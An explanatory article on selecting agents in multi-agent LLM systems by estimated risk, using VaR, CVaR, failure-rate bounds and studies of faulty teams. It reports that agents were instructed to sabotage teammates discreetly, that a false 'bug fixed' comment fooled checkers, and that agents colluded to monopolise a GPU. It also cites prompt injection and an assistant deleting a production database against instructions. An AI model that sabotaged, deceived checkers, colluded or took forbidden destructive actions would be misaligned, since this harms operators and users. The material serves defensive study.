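# Selecting agents by estimated risk in multi-agent LLM systems

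## What it means to select agents by risk

A multi-agent LLM system divides a task among several agents, each a large language model (LLM) with its own instructions, memory and tools. Such a system often has more agents available than a task needs. Agents are usually chosen for their expected performance, meaning how often they get the right answer and at what price. Selection by estimated risk also considers how likely each agent is to fail badly or cause harm, and how serious the harm would be. The risk measures come from control theory and finance and are decades old, but their application to LLM agents is recent and direct evidence is still limited.

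### One job and the agents that could do it

*Risk-Sensitive Agent Compositions* (Shabadi and Alur, 2025) gives the example of a user who names a country and asks for a chart of its literacy rate over five decades. One agent fetches the figures from either UNESCO or the World Bank, and another writes the Python script that draws the chart. A careful operator would add a third agent to check the chart against the source. If each role has two candidates, the pool (all the agents available for selection) holds six. The team is the group chosen from the pool for a task, here three agents. The selector is the program or model that chooses the team. It can be a few lines of code with a table of past results, a small trained model, or another LLM.

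Commercial systems already divide research in roughly this way. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that plans the work and creates subagents to search in parallel. A citation agent then matches claims to sources. In Anthropic's internal test, Claude Opus 4 leading a group of Claude Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. But multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) as ordinary chats.

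All the agents in that system run on one company's models. Selection is harder when agents come from different sources. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, consider a system whose expert agents come from several specialised companies, with no central control over their quality. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, give a similar example from within a single organisation, where the personnel, IT and finance departments each automate their own work and their agents must then interact.

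### Faulty agents and malicious agents

A faulty agent, such as a coding agent that regularly produces buggy scripts, makes frequent errors that nobody intended. A malicious agent is one that somebody has built, instructed or compromised to cause harm. An attacker can compromise a retrieval agent mid-job by planting text on a web page that the agent reads and treats as an instruction (a "prompt injection").

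Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, distinguish faulty agents from adversarial ones by whether they follow the prescribed protocol. A faulty agent follows it but gives wrong or noisy answers, while an adversarial agent departs from it and may, for instance, send different messages to different neighbours. They call both kinds "Byzantine", the term in distributed computing for components that behave arbitrarily, and assume that the other agents cannot tell them apart. Huang and colleagues use "faulty" for agents that are clumsy or even malicious.

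A track record predicts a faulty agent's behavior better than a malicious agent's. An agent that erred in 4% of past tasks through limited ability will probably keep erring at about that rate on similar tasks. A malicious agent can perform perfectly until a valuable request arrives, and it can report confidence unrelated to the quality of its answer. A selector should also treat the two differently, because a faulty agent may still be worth having on the team if others can correct it. Lee and colleagues accordingly regard faulty agents as only temporarily unreliable.

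### Four forms of the decision

The simplest form of selection is choosing one agent for one subtask. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built a selector of this type in *Optimal-Agent-Selection*. At each step, a small language model turns the task and the work done so far into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the current state. The selector compares this vector with vectors representing each agent's expertise and assigns the next step to the agent whose vector is closest.

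When one agent's output becomes the next agent's input, it makes more sense to choose the whole sequence than to choose each agent separately. A retrieval agent that returns a messy table makes the task harder for any coding agent after it. Order also matters. Wang and colleagues ran the same five agents in two different orders, and one order was clearly more accurate with each of four underlying models. Shabadi and Alur represent the options as an "agent graph", where each edge is an agent and each path from start to finish is a workable sequence. The number of paths can grow exponentially. Ten stages with three candidates each allow 59,049 sequences, so their algorithm, BucketedVaR, builds a path stage by stage instead of testing every one.

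A selector may instead pick a subset of agents to work together on a request. *SGTO-MAS* (Jamshidi, 2026) represents this choice as a row of zeros and ones, one digit per agent in the pool, and searches for the row that best balances quality, security and cost. Activating every agent raises the cost and gives an attacker more points of entry, but activating too few leaves little protection against a single error.

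Finally, a system can let every agent answer and give the answers different weights. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) describes an earlier framework that replaced "one agent, one vote" with votes weighted by reputation. Lee and colleagues combine weighting with exclusion. In their method, each agent scores its neighbours' answers, drops a limited number of the lowest-scoring ones, and revises its own answer using the remaining answers and their scores. Weighting applies only to agents' answers, so it cannot undo actions they have already taken, such as deleting a file or sending a private record to an outside address.

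### Why the average is not enough

Evaluations of agents mostly report a mean success rate. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) object that this figure counts a harmless formatting error the same as a deleted file. They cite Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a production database despite instructions that forbade it. When they tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, most violations were of low or moderate severity, and serious ones were rare. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) also describes it as common for most of an agent's failures to be benign but some to be catastrophic.

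Rabanser and colleagues therefore keep safety out of their overall reliability score, where an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would look excellent. Their separate safety score still partly has this problem, because it is one minus the probability of a violation times its average severity, and that product is itself a mean. For example, a hypothetical agent that commits a violation of the highest severity (weight 1.0) in 1% of tasks would score 0.99, as would one that commits a violation of the lowest severity (weight 0.25) in 4%. The difference between them shows only in the probability and severity figures, which Rabanser and colleagues also report.

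A selector needs to measure the bad runs directly. Let the loss L measure how badly one run violated a requirement such as safety or privacy. Suppose Agent A has a loss of 0 in 19 of 20 runs and 10 in the remaining one, while Agent B has a loss of 0.6 in every run.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B | Agent with the lower figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean loss | 0.5 | 0.6 | A |
| Value-at-risk at 10% | 0 | 0.6 | A |
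| Conditional value-at-risk at 10% | 5 | 0.6 | B |

The mean is simple: (19 × 0 + 10) / 20 = 0.5 for A, and 0.6 for B.

Value-at-risk (VaR) starts from a risk budget α, the fraction of runs in which the operator will tolerate a loss above the stated limit. VaR is the lowest limit that respects this budget:

VaR(α) = the smallest q for which P(L ≤ q) ≥ 1 − α

With α = 10%, at least 90% of runs must have a loss of q or less. For A, q = 0 is enough, since 95% of its runs have a loss of 0. For B, no run has a loss below 0.6, so the VaR is 0.6. A selector that minimises VaR would pick A, even if A's one bad run had a loss of 10,000. *Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2001) criticises VaR in banking because it marks where the worst cases begin but does not measure how serious they are.

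Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average loss over the worst fraction α of runs. Other names for it are expected shortfall and average value-at-risk. The formula averages VaR over all budgets γ from zero up to α:

CVaR(α) = (1/α) × ∫ VaR(γ) dγ, with γ running from 0 to α

For A, VaR(γ) is 10 as long as γ is below 5% and 0 from there on. The integral is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, and dividing it by 0.10 gives 5. Sorting the runs, as Acerbi and Tasche recommend, gives the same result. The worst 10% of 20 runs are two runs, with losses of 10 and 0, and their average is 5. B's two worst runs both have a loss of 0.6, so a selector that minimises CVaR picks B.

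Many texts, including Shabadi and Alur, also write CVaR as the expected loss given that the loss is at least VaR, which gives the wrong answer here. The two expressions agree when losses vary continuously, but agent A's losses take only two values. Its VaR is 0, so all 20 runs have a loss of at least VaR, and the formula returns the plain mean of 0.5. A is then chosen again. *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) warns about this definition for the same reason. Discrete losses will be common with LLM agents, because many records show only whether a harmful outcome occurred.

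VaR can also be very sensitive to the choice of budget. A's VaR is 0 at a budget of 5% and 10 at 4.9%, and *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, a companion paper by Acerbi and Tasche, points out this sensitivity for losses of this kind. CVaR changes smoothly with the budget. A's CVaR is 0.5/α at any budget α of 5% or more, so B remains the better choice up to a budget of about 83%.

CVaR also requires someone to assign a number to the loss in the bad run, whereas VaR needs little more than a ranking of outcomes from better to worse. If A's bad run had a loss of 1 instead of 10, its CVaR would be 0.5 and CVaR would favour A. At any loss between 1.2 and 12, the mean favours A and CVaR favours B. The operator has to judge whether a leaked record counts as a loss of 1 or 10.

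### How risk accumulates over a team

The harm rate is the share of runs in which a defined harmful outcome occurs. Assume, again with invented numbers, that a task passes through five agents with a harm rate of 4% each and that their failures are independent. All five finish without harm with probability 0.96 to the fifth power, or 81.5%, so the harm rate per task is 18.5%. With five agents at 0.5% each, it falls to 2.5%. Replacing just one of the 4% agents with a 0.5% agent lowers it only to 15.5%, so a selector that improves a single position in a long chain does little to reduce the harm rate per task.

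VaR can hide this accumulation. For requirements such as safety and privacy, Shabadi and Alur define the loss of a sequence as the largest loss of any agent in it. Three agents like A each have a VaR of 0 at a budget of 10%. When they run in sequence, the probability that at least one has its bad run is 14.3%. This exceeds the budget, so the VaR of the sequence is 10.

Even if the agents' failures are not independent, the harm rate per task cannot exceed the sum of their individual rates, here 5 × 4% = 20%. If all five agents always failed on the same tasks, the rate would be only 4%. Correlated failures are therefore no great threat to a simple chain, but they are a serious threat when one agent checks another's work. If a coding agent errs in 4% of tasks and a checking agent overlooks errors in 4%, then 0.16% of tasks get through with an error when the failures are independent, and the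 full 4% when they coincide completely. Reid and colleagues consider this a realistic concern, since agents built on similar models tend to be vulnerable to the same inputs.

They also describe a mechanism that the arithmetic leaves out. In their hypothetical supply chain, a forecasting agent misreads a bar chart and reports demand of 105,000 units instead of 10,500. The procurement agent accepts the number and places rush orders for the material. Testing the procurement agent on sound forecasts would not have revealed the problem, because it did its own job correctly. Harm rates measured one agent at a time can therefore understate the team's harm rate.

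### Where risk-sensitive choice comes from

In control theory the idea goes back at least to *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (Howard and Matheson, 1972). A Markov decision process models step-by-step choices in which each action leads to the next state with a known probability. Howard and Matheson replaced the expected reward with the "certain equivalent", the sure amount that a risk-averse decision-maker would accept instead of the gamble. For losses, it is (1/γ) × log E[exp(γL)], where γ is now the degree of risk aversion. With γ = 0.1, the certain equivalent is a loss of about 0.82 for agent A and 0.6 for B, so B is also the better choice by this older measure.

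Finance contributed a set of requirements for risk measures. In *Coherent Measures of Risk* (1999), Artzner, Delbaen, Eber and Heath proposed that the risk of a combined portfolio should never exceed the sum of the risks of its parts. CVaR meets this requirement, but VaR does not. For the three agents in a row, the VaR of the total loss is 10, while the VaRs of their individual losses add up to 0. Shabadi and Alur draw on both traditions but minimise the risk of the largest loss in a sequence, whereas earlier work on planning usually considered the accumulated loss.

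Ordinary LLM routing assigns each query to one of several models, with goals other than reducing risk. *From Sampled Outcomes to Capability Distributions* (2026) describes it as usually balancing response quality against inference cost, and *RouteJudge* (2026) adds latency and task requirements. The scoring rule that Wang and colleagues use to train their selector is typical. It gives no credit to a sequence of agents that reaches a wrong answer, and it scores correct sequences higher the fewer tokens they use. One of their test tasks is to predict from medical records how a patient will leave hospital. Under this rule, a sequence in which an agent exposed those records to an outsider would score the same as one that kept them private, provided both predicted correctly and used the same number of tokens.

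## Deciding whether selection can help: the damage one bad agent does

Removing a bad agent can at most undo the damage that agent does to the team. Before building a selector, an operator should therefore measure this damage by running the team with the suspect agent, then with a sound agent in the same role, and taking the difference. Several experiments with LLM teams have made similar comparisons, but they measured task score rather than harm rate. Their results show how much quality a selector could recover, and only by analogy how much harm it could prevent.

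### Planting errors in a working team

Huang and colleagues built two tools for producing faulty agents. AutoTransform passes an agent's profile (the standing instructions that define its role) to an LLM. The LLM identifies the agent's task, lists errors that teammates would probably miss, and rewrites the profile so that the agent keeps doing its job but makes those errors. AutoInject leaves the agent unchanged and corrupts its messages before they reach the other agents. The experimenter sets the share of messages to corrupt (100% by default), the share of lines or sentences to corrupt in each message (20% by default), and the type of error. AutoTransform doesn't offer this control, because an agent instructed to make errors sometimes doesn't make them.

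Huang and colleagues applied both tools to six existing multi-agent systems running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Each test had one faulty agent, and the other agents received no warning. The tasks were 164 Python programming problems, 50 arithmetic problems with hidden traps, 100 ambiguous sentences to translate and 80 pairs of chatbot answers to compare, all scored from 0 to 100.

| Structure | Systems, with number of agents and the faulty one | Average drop in score (points) |
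|---|---|---|
| Linear: each agent passes its work to the next | MetaGPT (5, engineer); Self-collaboration (3, coder) | 23.7 |
| Flat: all agents talk to each other | Camel (2, assistant); SPP (2 to 5, programmer) | 10.5 |
| Hierarchical: one agent sits above others that confer | MAD (3, debater); AgentVerse (4, solver) | 5.5 |

The order was the same for both models and both tools, but the exact sizes are less reliable. The paper's conclusion gives the drop for hierarchical systems as 12.1% with one tool and 9.2% with the other, without explaining the difference from 5.5%. The mix of tasks may also make the linear and flat structures look worse than they are. Self-collaboration and SPP ran only on programming, where a faulty agent did the most damage (22.6 points, against 9.9 in arithmetic, 5.4 in comparing answers and 4.7 in translation).

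Huang and colleagues attribute the advantage of hierarchical systems to redundancy. The agent at the top sees several answers to the same sub-task, so one bad answer is less likely to get through. In the linear systems, the faulty agent was the only one writing the code. Selection can therefore help most in roles filled by only one agent. The damage a faulty agent can do there is large compared with the benefit of using a team, since teams without a faulty agent beat a single agent by only about 5 points.

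In both MetaGPT and Camel, a faulty agent also did more damage when its role was to assign work than when it was to carry the work out. On the programming problems, MetaGPT scored 26.8 with a faulty engineer and 22.0 with a faulty product manager. Camel scored 29.3 when the faulty agent was the assistant and 25.3 when it was the agent that instructs the assistant.

An agent's error rate is a poor guide to how much it harms the team. Code that ran but did the wrong thing hurt the teams more than code with broken syntax, which other agents spotted easily. When AutoInject raised the share of lines with errors in a message from 40% to 60%, three of the six systems scored better, because the errors had become obvious and teammates asked for corrections. In a few settings, teams scored higher with planted errors than without them, by up to 12.1% for the debate system MAD. In one Camel conversation,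 a teammate noticed the planted bug and asked for a rewrite, which also fixed a genuine bug that nobody had mentioned.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o are now several generations old. Newer models may catch more of their teammates' mistakes, but they may also be better at sabotage. Under AutoTransform, the GPT-3.5 teams lost 11.4 points and the GPT-4o teams lost 18.2. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to GPT-4o's greater skill at following the instruction to make mistakes discreetly.

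### One weak member among five

A less able agent can damage a team even when it isn't told to make mistakes. In *Is a team only as strong as its weakest link?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with a MetaGPT team of a product manager, architect, project manager, engineer and tester, asked to program the game Snake. When all five agents ran on Qwen Plus, the team delivered all six required functions. The researchers then switched one agent at a time to the weaker Qwen1.5-32b and ran each version about ten times.

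A weak engineer brought the completion rate to zero, but the team kept producing code at an apparently efficient rate, so a selector that tracked lines of code per token would not have detected the failure. A weak architect raised costs considerably and lowered completion. A weak product manager or project manager also lowered performance, but neither made the project fail. A weak tester lowered completion too, but it reduced costs because it sent less code back to the engineer for debugging. A selector that put too much weight on cost might therefore choose the weak tester over a better one.

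When several members were weak, their effects multiplied. Let P(m) be the team's performance with only member m weak, as a fraction of the intact team's performance. Xu and colleagues found that

P(team) = P(m₁) × P(m₂) × … over all the weak members

fitted their results well. The formula has a consequence for selection. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of three weak members alone would reduce completion to 80%. Together they reduce it to 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%. Replacing one of them raises completion to 64%, replacing a second raises it to 80%, and replacing the third raises it to 100%. The gains are 13, 16 and 20 percentage points, so a selector that fixes one position and stops collects the smallest of them. If one factor is zero, as with the weak engineer, improving any other member achieves nothing until the selector has replaced that one.

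The evidence for multiplication is thin. The researchers added weak members in a fixed order, with the engineer fourth. From that point the predicted and actual completion rates were both zero, so only the versions with two and three weak members really tested the formula for completion. They report consistent results with other models, but Snake is a small program and a larger project could behave differently.

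### Teams that dilute their best member

In an open discussion, weak members can also do damage by watering down a strong member's answer. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026), teams of four agents talked for four rounds and then voted. In one task, the agents ranked 15 items by their usefulness after a crash landing on the Moon. Error was the total distance of the items from their places in NASA's ranking. The researchers could make any agent an expert by giving it NASA's reasoning.

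| Who answered | Ranking error |
|---|---|
| One expert alone | 15.0 |
| Four experts | 16.2 |
| One expert and three non-experts, expert not identified | 25.1 |
| One expert and three non-experts, expert identified | 25.4 |

This comes close to a direct test of selection. Replacing the three non-experts with experts cut the error by more than a third, and letting the expert answer alone worked about as well. The figure for four experts comes from few runs, but two other ranking tasks showed the same pattern. Telling the team who the expert was made no difference here and little in a similar task about a yacht fire, but it cut the error from 6.1 to 4.6 in a task about a student election.

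The paper also tested teams of different models on five question-answering and reasoning benchmarks. It compared them with a very demanding standard, an ideal selector that finds a model with the right answer to each question whenever the team has one. According to the results table, teams that did not know who the expert was fell 6.3% to 41.1% short of this ideal. These are the paper's best-known figures, but its conclusion wrongly attributes them to teams that did know. Teams that knew the expert fell 3.7% to 24.2% short, and on four of the five benchmarks they beat their best single member. No real selector could have given them this information, since the researchers identified the expert for each question from the models' actual results.

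An operator who must choose one model for all questions should compare the team with its best single member. Teams that did not know which member was the expert trailed their best member by 0.5 to 2 points on four benchmarks. On the fifth, the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, they trailed by 10.5 points. The strongest model scored 73.5% alone, and the two weakest scored 37.5% and 33.5%. Dropping members is likely to bring a clear gain when abilities differ this widely, but little when the team already performs almost as well as its best member.

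Pappu and colleagues attribute the loss to compromise. In one transcript, the expert explained why a heating unit is of little use on the sunlit side of the Moon, but a teammate still proposed moving it up to eighth place as a compromise. Across transcripts of the Moon and election tasks, the gap between team and expert was larger when non-experts compromised more (correlations of 0.55 and 0.69) and smaller when they deferred more to the expert. The yacht task showed the same tendency, but it was not statistically significant. These correlations don't establish that compromise caused the gap, and the suggestion that training for agreeableness causes the behaviour remains untested.

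A selector that only passes its estimates to the team as advice may therefore achieve little. The researchers let an automatic optimiser rewrite the advice for the Moon task, and the error fell from 23.2 to 16.8, still above the 13.6 the expert achieved alone. However, the winning prompt instructed the agents to copy the expert's ranking exactly, so the other three members contributed almost nothing while adding to the running cost.

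### Why compromise protects against a saboteur

Compromise limits the influence of any single agent. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an item belongs in 2nd place and four agents average their proposals. Three uninformed agents say 6th. If the fourth is an expert who says 2nd, the team puts the item 5th. If the fourth is a saboteur who says 14th, the team puts it 8th. In both cases the fourth agent moves the result only a quarter of the way from the others' proposal to its own, so the team loses most of the expert's knowledge but also avoids most of the sabotage.

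Pappu and colleagues tested this by giving one member the worst possible ranking and telling it to make the team fail. The teams lost little accuracy on either the Moon or the yacht task. However, the researchers ran only three trials per condition, and they suggest dilution as an explanation without demonstrating it. The team's resistance also depends on the saboteur failing to persuade anyone. Huang and colleagues cite an earlier study of debating agents in which persuasive skill was crucial to a successful attack.

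Averaging also needs several answers to the same question. In a linear team, no other agent writes a version of the code to average with a malicious coder's. Where averaging does protect the team, a selector that tells the team to defer to one trusted agent removes that protection, so the agent can do full damage if the selector has misjudged it. Fault-tolerant aggregation, covered later with the protection of risk estimates, is meant to keep the protection while wasting less expertise than averaging does.

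### Remove the agent, check its work or rearrange the team

Huang and colleagues tested two ways of repairing a team without removing any agents. The Challenger adds to every agent's profile an instruction to question the messages it receives. The Inspector is an extra agent that intercepts all messages and corrects the errors it finds. The programming scores for Self-collaboration, the three-agent linear system, were as follows.

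| Repair | No planted errors | AutoTransform | AutoInject |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2 | 43.3 | 40.9 |
| Challenger | 74.6 | 70.7 | 72.0 |
| Inspector | 76.4 | 74.4 | 67.7 |
| Both | 76.8 | 75.0 | 73.8 |

The paper's claim of recovering up to 96.4% of the loss comes from the AutoTransform column: (75.0 − 43.3) / (76.2 − 43.3). Against AutoInject the figure is 93%. A perfect selector that swapped the faulty coder for a sound one would have restored the score to 76.2, only 1.2 points above the score with both repairs in place under AutoTransform and 2.4 points above it under AutoInject. In this system, checking left very little for selection to improve, and it did not require anyone to know which agent was faulty.

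Checking suits errors that another agent can recognise and correct before they take effect. It requires extra model calls on every task, even when nothing is wrong. It is also weaker against deception. Huang and colleagues found that a code comment claiming that a bug had been fixed could lead agents in all six systems to accept the faulty code. These average scores also do not show how well checking works against rare, severe failures.

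Removal is the better response when an error takes effect before anyone can check it, or when the operator has good reason to think an agent is malicious. It is also worth considering when an agent makes mistakes so often that correcting them takes more work than replacing the agent. But removal requires a risk estimate good enough to identify the agent, and a better candidate for the same role, since a linear team, for example, cannot do without its coder. The team may also lose whatever the faulty agent does well.

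Changing who talks to whom is useful when the operator expects trouble but cannot tell where it will come from. The results for hierarchical teams suggest giving a critical sub-task to two agents and letting a third compare their answers. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade-off familiar from distributed computing. If one agent assigns all the work, there are fewer conflicts over shared files, but one slow agent can hold up the whole team. If agents pick their own tasks, the team can work around a slow agent, but the agents are more likely to overwrite each other's work.

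The safest structure depends on the task. Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) gave harmful requests to systems with different structures. A star, in which all messages pass through a central agent, was the riskiest structure for tasks in a web browser and the safest for writing code. The attacker was a malicious user, not a malicious agent, so the results do not show which structure best contains a bad team member. They still give operators a reason to test a new structure before relying on it.

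### Harm between agents that are each acceptable

Selection also has a limit that better risk estimates cannot remove. As Reid and colleagues put it, "A collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents." One cause they list is that agents can each pursue a reasonable goal and together produce a poor result. In the experiment by Hagag and colleagues, agents that would refuse a harmful request on their own sometimes completed it once the system had split it into innocent-looking parts.

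Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, set up a case of this kind. Three agents, A, B and C, queue in that order for one graphics processor. Each has a job with a 6-hour first stage and a 4-hour second stage, and aims to finish it as cheaply as possible. The first 20 hours of processor time cost $30 an hour, and the next 24 cost $150 an hour. Each agent starts with $180, which exactly covers the first stage at the low rate, and earns $500 for completing that stage. The second stage would cost $600 at the high rate, which no agent can afford, so an agent can finish only if both its stages fit into the first 20 hours.

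An agent that completes a stage goes to the back of the queue and may move one other agent to the front. When this move was free, the processor tended to serve A, C, A and C. Those four stages take 6 + 6 + 4 + 4 = 20 hours, which is the entire cheap period, so B could not finish its job. In four of six trials A used the move after its first stage, never for B. C moved A to the front in four trials and B in the other two. One of C's logs contains the sentence "By reciprocating, I solidify a powerful alliance."

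A selector that screened these agents one at a time would have found no reason to exclude any of them, because they followed the rules and pursued the goal in their instructions. A replacement for A with the same goal would have faced the same incentive, so the remedy has to be a change to the rules. When the researchers charged $80 for the move, the alliance between A and C broke up earlier, and fewer trials ended with a monopoly. They also report that, across experiments of this type, warning agents to behave fairly was often not enough while the rules still rewarded unfair behavior.

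The case is a less clear example of damage to the whole system. The three jobs needed 30 cheap hours and only 20 were available, so at least one agent had to fail under any schedule. Without the move, all three agents would have completed their first stage, leaving 2 cheap hours, and none could have completed its second. The alliance completed two jobs, while only A finished under the $80 fee. B was harmed, and whether that counts as a failure depends on how much the operator values fair access compared with the number of completed jobs.

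### A test before building a selector

An operator can find out at fairly low cost whether selection is the right approach by running each version of the team several times on a sample of real tasks.

1. Run the team with the suspect agent and then with a sound agent in its place, recording both task score and harm rate. If the difference is no larger than the normal variation between runs, selection has nothing to recover.
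2. Add a checking agent and repeat both runs. The difference that remains is the most that selection can add to checking.
3. Try the other candidates for the role. If they all fail at about the same rate, or on the same tasks, choosing among them will not help, and the operator needs a better pool or a different structure.
4. Look at the harm that remains when every member is sound. It comes from the task or from the way the agents interact, and calls for changes to permissions, incentives or rules.

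The first two differences apply only to tasks where a bad agent is on the team. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this happens in one task out of ten and lowers the score by 30 points, even with a checker in place. The average loss is then 3 points per task. A selector that detects the bad agent half the time, and always has a sound replacement, recovers 1.5 of those points. The operator must weigh this gain against the cost of running the selector and the points lost whenever it rejects a good agent by mistake.

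## Estimating each agent's risk

In the experiments with planted errors, the researchers knew which agent was bad, but a selector has to infer this. It does so by estimating each agent's risk, meaning the agent's future losses or harm rate, and it can use four kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What it needs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before use | Prepared tests and a way to mark them | Failures nobody wrote a test for |
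| Outcomes of past tasks | Many finished tasks with reliable labels | Rare harms, and agents with little history |
| The agent's own forecasts | A forecast before each task and the result afterwards | Rare harms, and false forecasts until enough results contradict them |
| Signals from the current run | Access to the agents' messages or word probabilities | Harm done before the signal appears |

### Testing agents before use

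*From Tasks to Teams* presents M-SAEA, an auditing agent for agent teams that handle money. It runs ten probes across four layers: the model, the workflow, the interaction between agents, and the surrounding system. It produces risk scores from 0 to 100 with a written explanation. The test covered six models in financial management, web shopping and transactional services. According to the paper's abstract, M-SAEA detected most unsafe runs and raised false alarms on only a few safe ones. It also found hazards that ordinary benchmarks do not measure, such as outdated information and conflicts between agents acting at the same time. A selector would need the exact detection and false-alarm rates to convert these scores into harm rates.

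*Position* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes SAEA, a similar auditor for single agents. After an agent carries out a task, SAEA examines its decisions from start to finish. To detect invented facts, it compares the agent's claims with a source such as Yahoo Finance and records 1 for a mismatch and 0 otherwise. Other metrics cover errors that spread from step to step, sensitivity to prompt wording, and resistance to manipulation. Chen and colleagues cite Freysa, an AI agent that lost $47,000 when users manipulated it into bypassing its security checks, a weakness that a benchmark of financial accuracy would not have tested for.

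*TrinityGuard* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tests for 20 risks: eight in single agents, six in the messages between agents and six in the system as a whole. It can fake messages, plant false entries in an agent's memory or impersonate a trusted agent. An LLM judge marks each test as passed or failed. For single-agent risks, the overall score is the average pass rate across agents, which can hide a weak one. If four agents pass every test and a fifth passes half, the average is still 90%. A selector should therefore use each agent's own pass rate, which TrinityGuard also reports.

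How often an agent causes harm depends on how often it is attacked as well as how often it fails under attack. Suppose a hypothetical agent obeys 30% of the malicious instructions planted in the material it reads. If 1% of its tasks contain such an instruction, it will obey a malicious instruction in 0.3% of its tasks. If it reads the open web and 20% of its tasks contain one, that rate rises to 6%.

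Tests of single agents also miss harm that arises only when agents interact, such as the alliance over the graphics processor. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that a group can have dangerous capabilities that no member has alone. Testing the whole team avoids this problem, but the result applies only to that team. Even the small pool for the literacy chart, with two candidates for each of three roles, allows eight teams.

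### Checking agents' own forecasts

An agent may have information relevant to a task that its past results do not contain, such as its current workload or whether a tool is working. *From Task Allocation to Risk Clearing* (Vassiliades, 2026) proposes using this information by having the available agents forecast how well they would do each task before it is assigned. A central program, the clearinghouse, then assigns the task by weighing the expected benefit against the risk. Afterwards, it compares the forecast with the result, and it can require a larger safety margin from agents that have been overconfident.

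The proposal comes in three versions. In the most detailed one, agents report a probability distribution for completion time, success and measures of harm, from which the clearinghouse can calculate CVaR. In a simpler one, they report a few figures, such as the probability of success and the expected time. In the simplest, agents list only what they can do, and the clearinghouse estimates their risk from logs of past tasks. This version is the easiest to introduce, but the clearinghouse has no information about a new agent.

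Vassiliades gives the example of a drone with six minutes to survey a stairwell. The drone reports a 90% chance of success and an 82% chance of finishing on time, and then finishes in 5.4 minutes. One result hardly tests the forecast. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the drone gives the same 82% forecast for 50 tasks and finishes 35 (70%) on time. The clearinghouse can then lower the drone's future forecasts by about 12 percentage points.

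Vassiliades suggests measuring such forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Lower scores are better. For the 50 drone tasks, a forecast of 82% scores 0.7 × (1 − 0.82)² + 0.3 × 0.82² = 0.224. A forecast of 70% would have scored 0.210. The Brier score therefore rewards an agent for reporting the probability it actually expects.

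This check is much weaker for rare harms. If an agent reports a 0.1% chance of harm and the true figure is 2%, there is still a 36% chance that 50 tasks will pass without any harm to contradict the forecast. A malicious agent can also submit false forecasts, which the later section on protecting the estimates discusses. Vassiliades outlines a simulated disaster-response test for the proposal but reports no experiment.

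### How much a short record can show

Past outcomes are the most direct evidence of an agent's risk because they come from the work the agent will do, but a small number of them can mislead. For example, if a new agent has completed 20 runs without a failure and an established agent has failed twice in 200, their observed failure rates are 0% and 1%, so a selector that ranks by observed rate chooses the new agent.

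An upper bound takes the length of the record into account. It is the highest true failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the results. If an agent fails with probability p in each run, independently of the other runs, the probability of 20 runs without a failure is (1 − p)²⁰. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 13.9%

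For the established agent, the bound is the value of p at which the probability of two or fewer failures in 200 runs falls to 5%:

(1 − p)²⁰⁰ + 200p(1 − p)¹⁹⁹ + 19,900p²(1 − p)¹⁹⁸ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3.1%

| Agent | Failures / runs | Observed rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 0 / 20 | 0% | 13.9% |
| Established | 2 / 200 | 1% | 3.1% |

Ranking by upper bound therefore favors the established agent. This is the more cautious choice, but it treats missing evidence as a sign of danger. The new agent would need 95 runs without a failure to match the established agent's bound, and it will never get them if the selector always prefers the established one. The operator has to supply those runs another way, such as on tasks where a person checks the output before it takes effect.

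A Bayesian estimate combines the record with a prior assumption about agents in general. With a record this short, that assumption can decide the ranking. If every failure rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely beforehand, the estimate is (failures + 1) / (runs + 2), which gives 4.5% for the new agent and 1.5% for the established one. If the operator instead knows that similar agents fail in about 1% of runs, and gives this knowledge the weight of 100 runs, the estimates become 1/120 = 0.8% and 3/300 = 1.0%, and the new agent is again the better choice.

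Estimating the risk of severe harms requires far longer records. An agent needs 299 runs without a failure to bring the upper bound below 1%, and 2,995 to bring it below 0.1%. Repeating nearly identical tasks does not help much, because the formula assumes independent runs. Few operators can observe thousands of realistic runs for every agent in a pool, so for rare harms they must rely partly on tests designed to provoke them.

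### Why the chosen agent looks safer than it is

Selecting the agent with the lowest observed failure rate from a large group also tends to underestimate its risk. Suppose 20 agents each have a true failure rate of 5% and 20 runs on record. Each has a 35.8% chance (0.95²⁰) of showing no failures, so about seven of the 20 will show none by luck. A selector that ranks by observed rate will pick one of these seven and estimate its risk as zero, but the agent will still fail in 5% of its tasks, like the others. If the selector fills all five positions in a chain this way, and failures are independent, 22.6% of tasks will involve at least one failure.

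The same effect puts well-tested agents at a disadvantage. Suppose an agent with a true failure rate of 1% replaces one of the 20, and it has failed twice in 200 runs. At least one of the other 19 will almost certainly have no recorded failures, so the selector will pass over the best agent in the pool.

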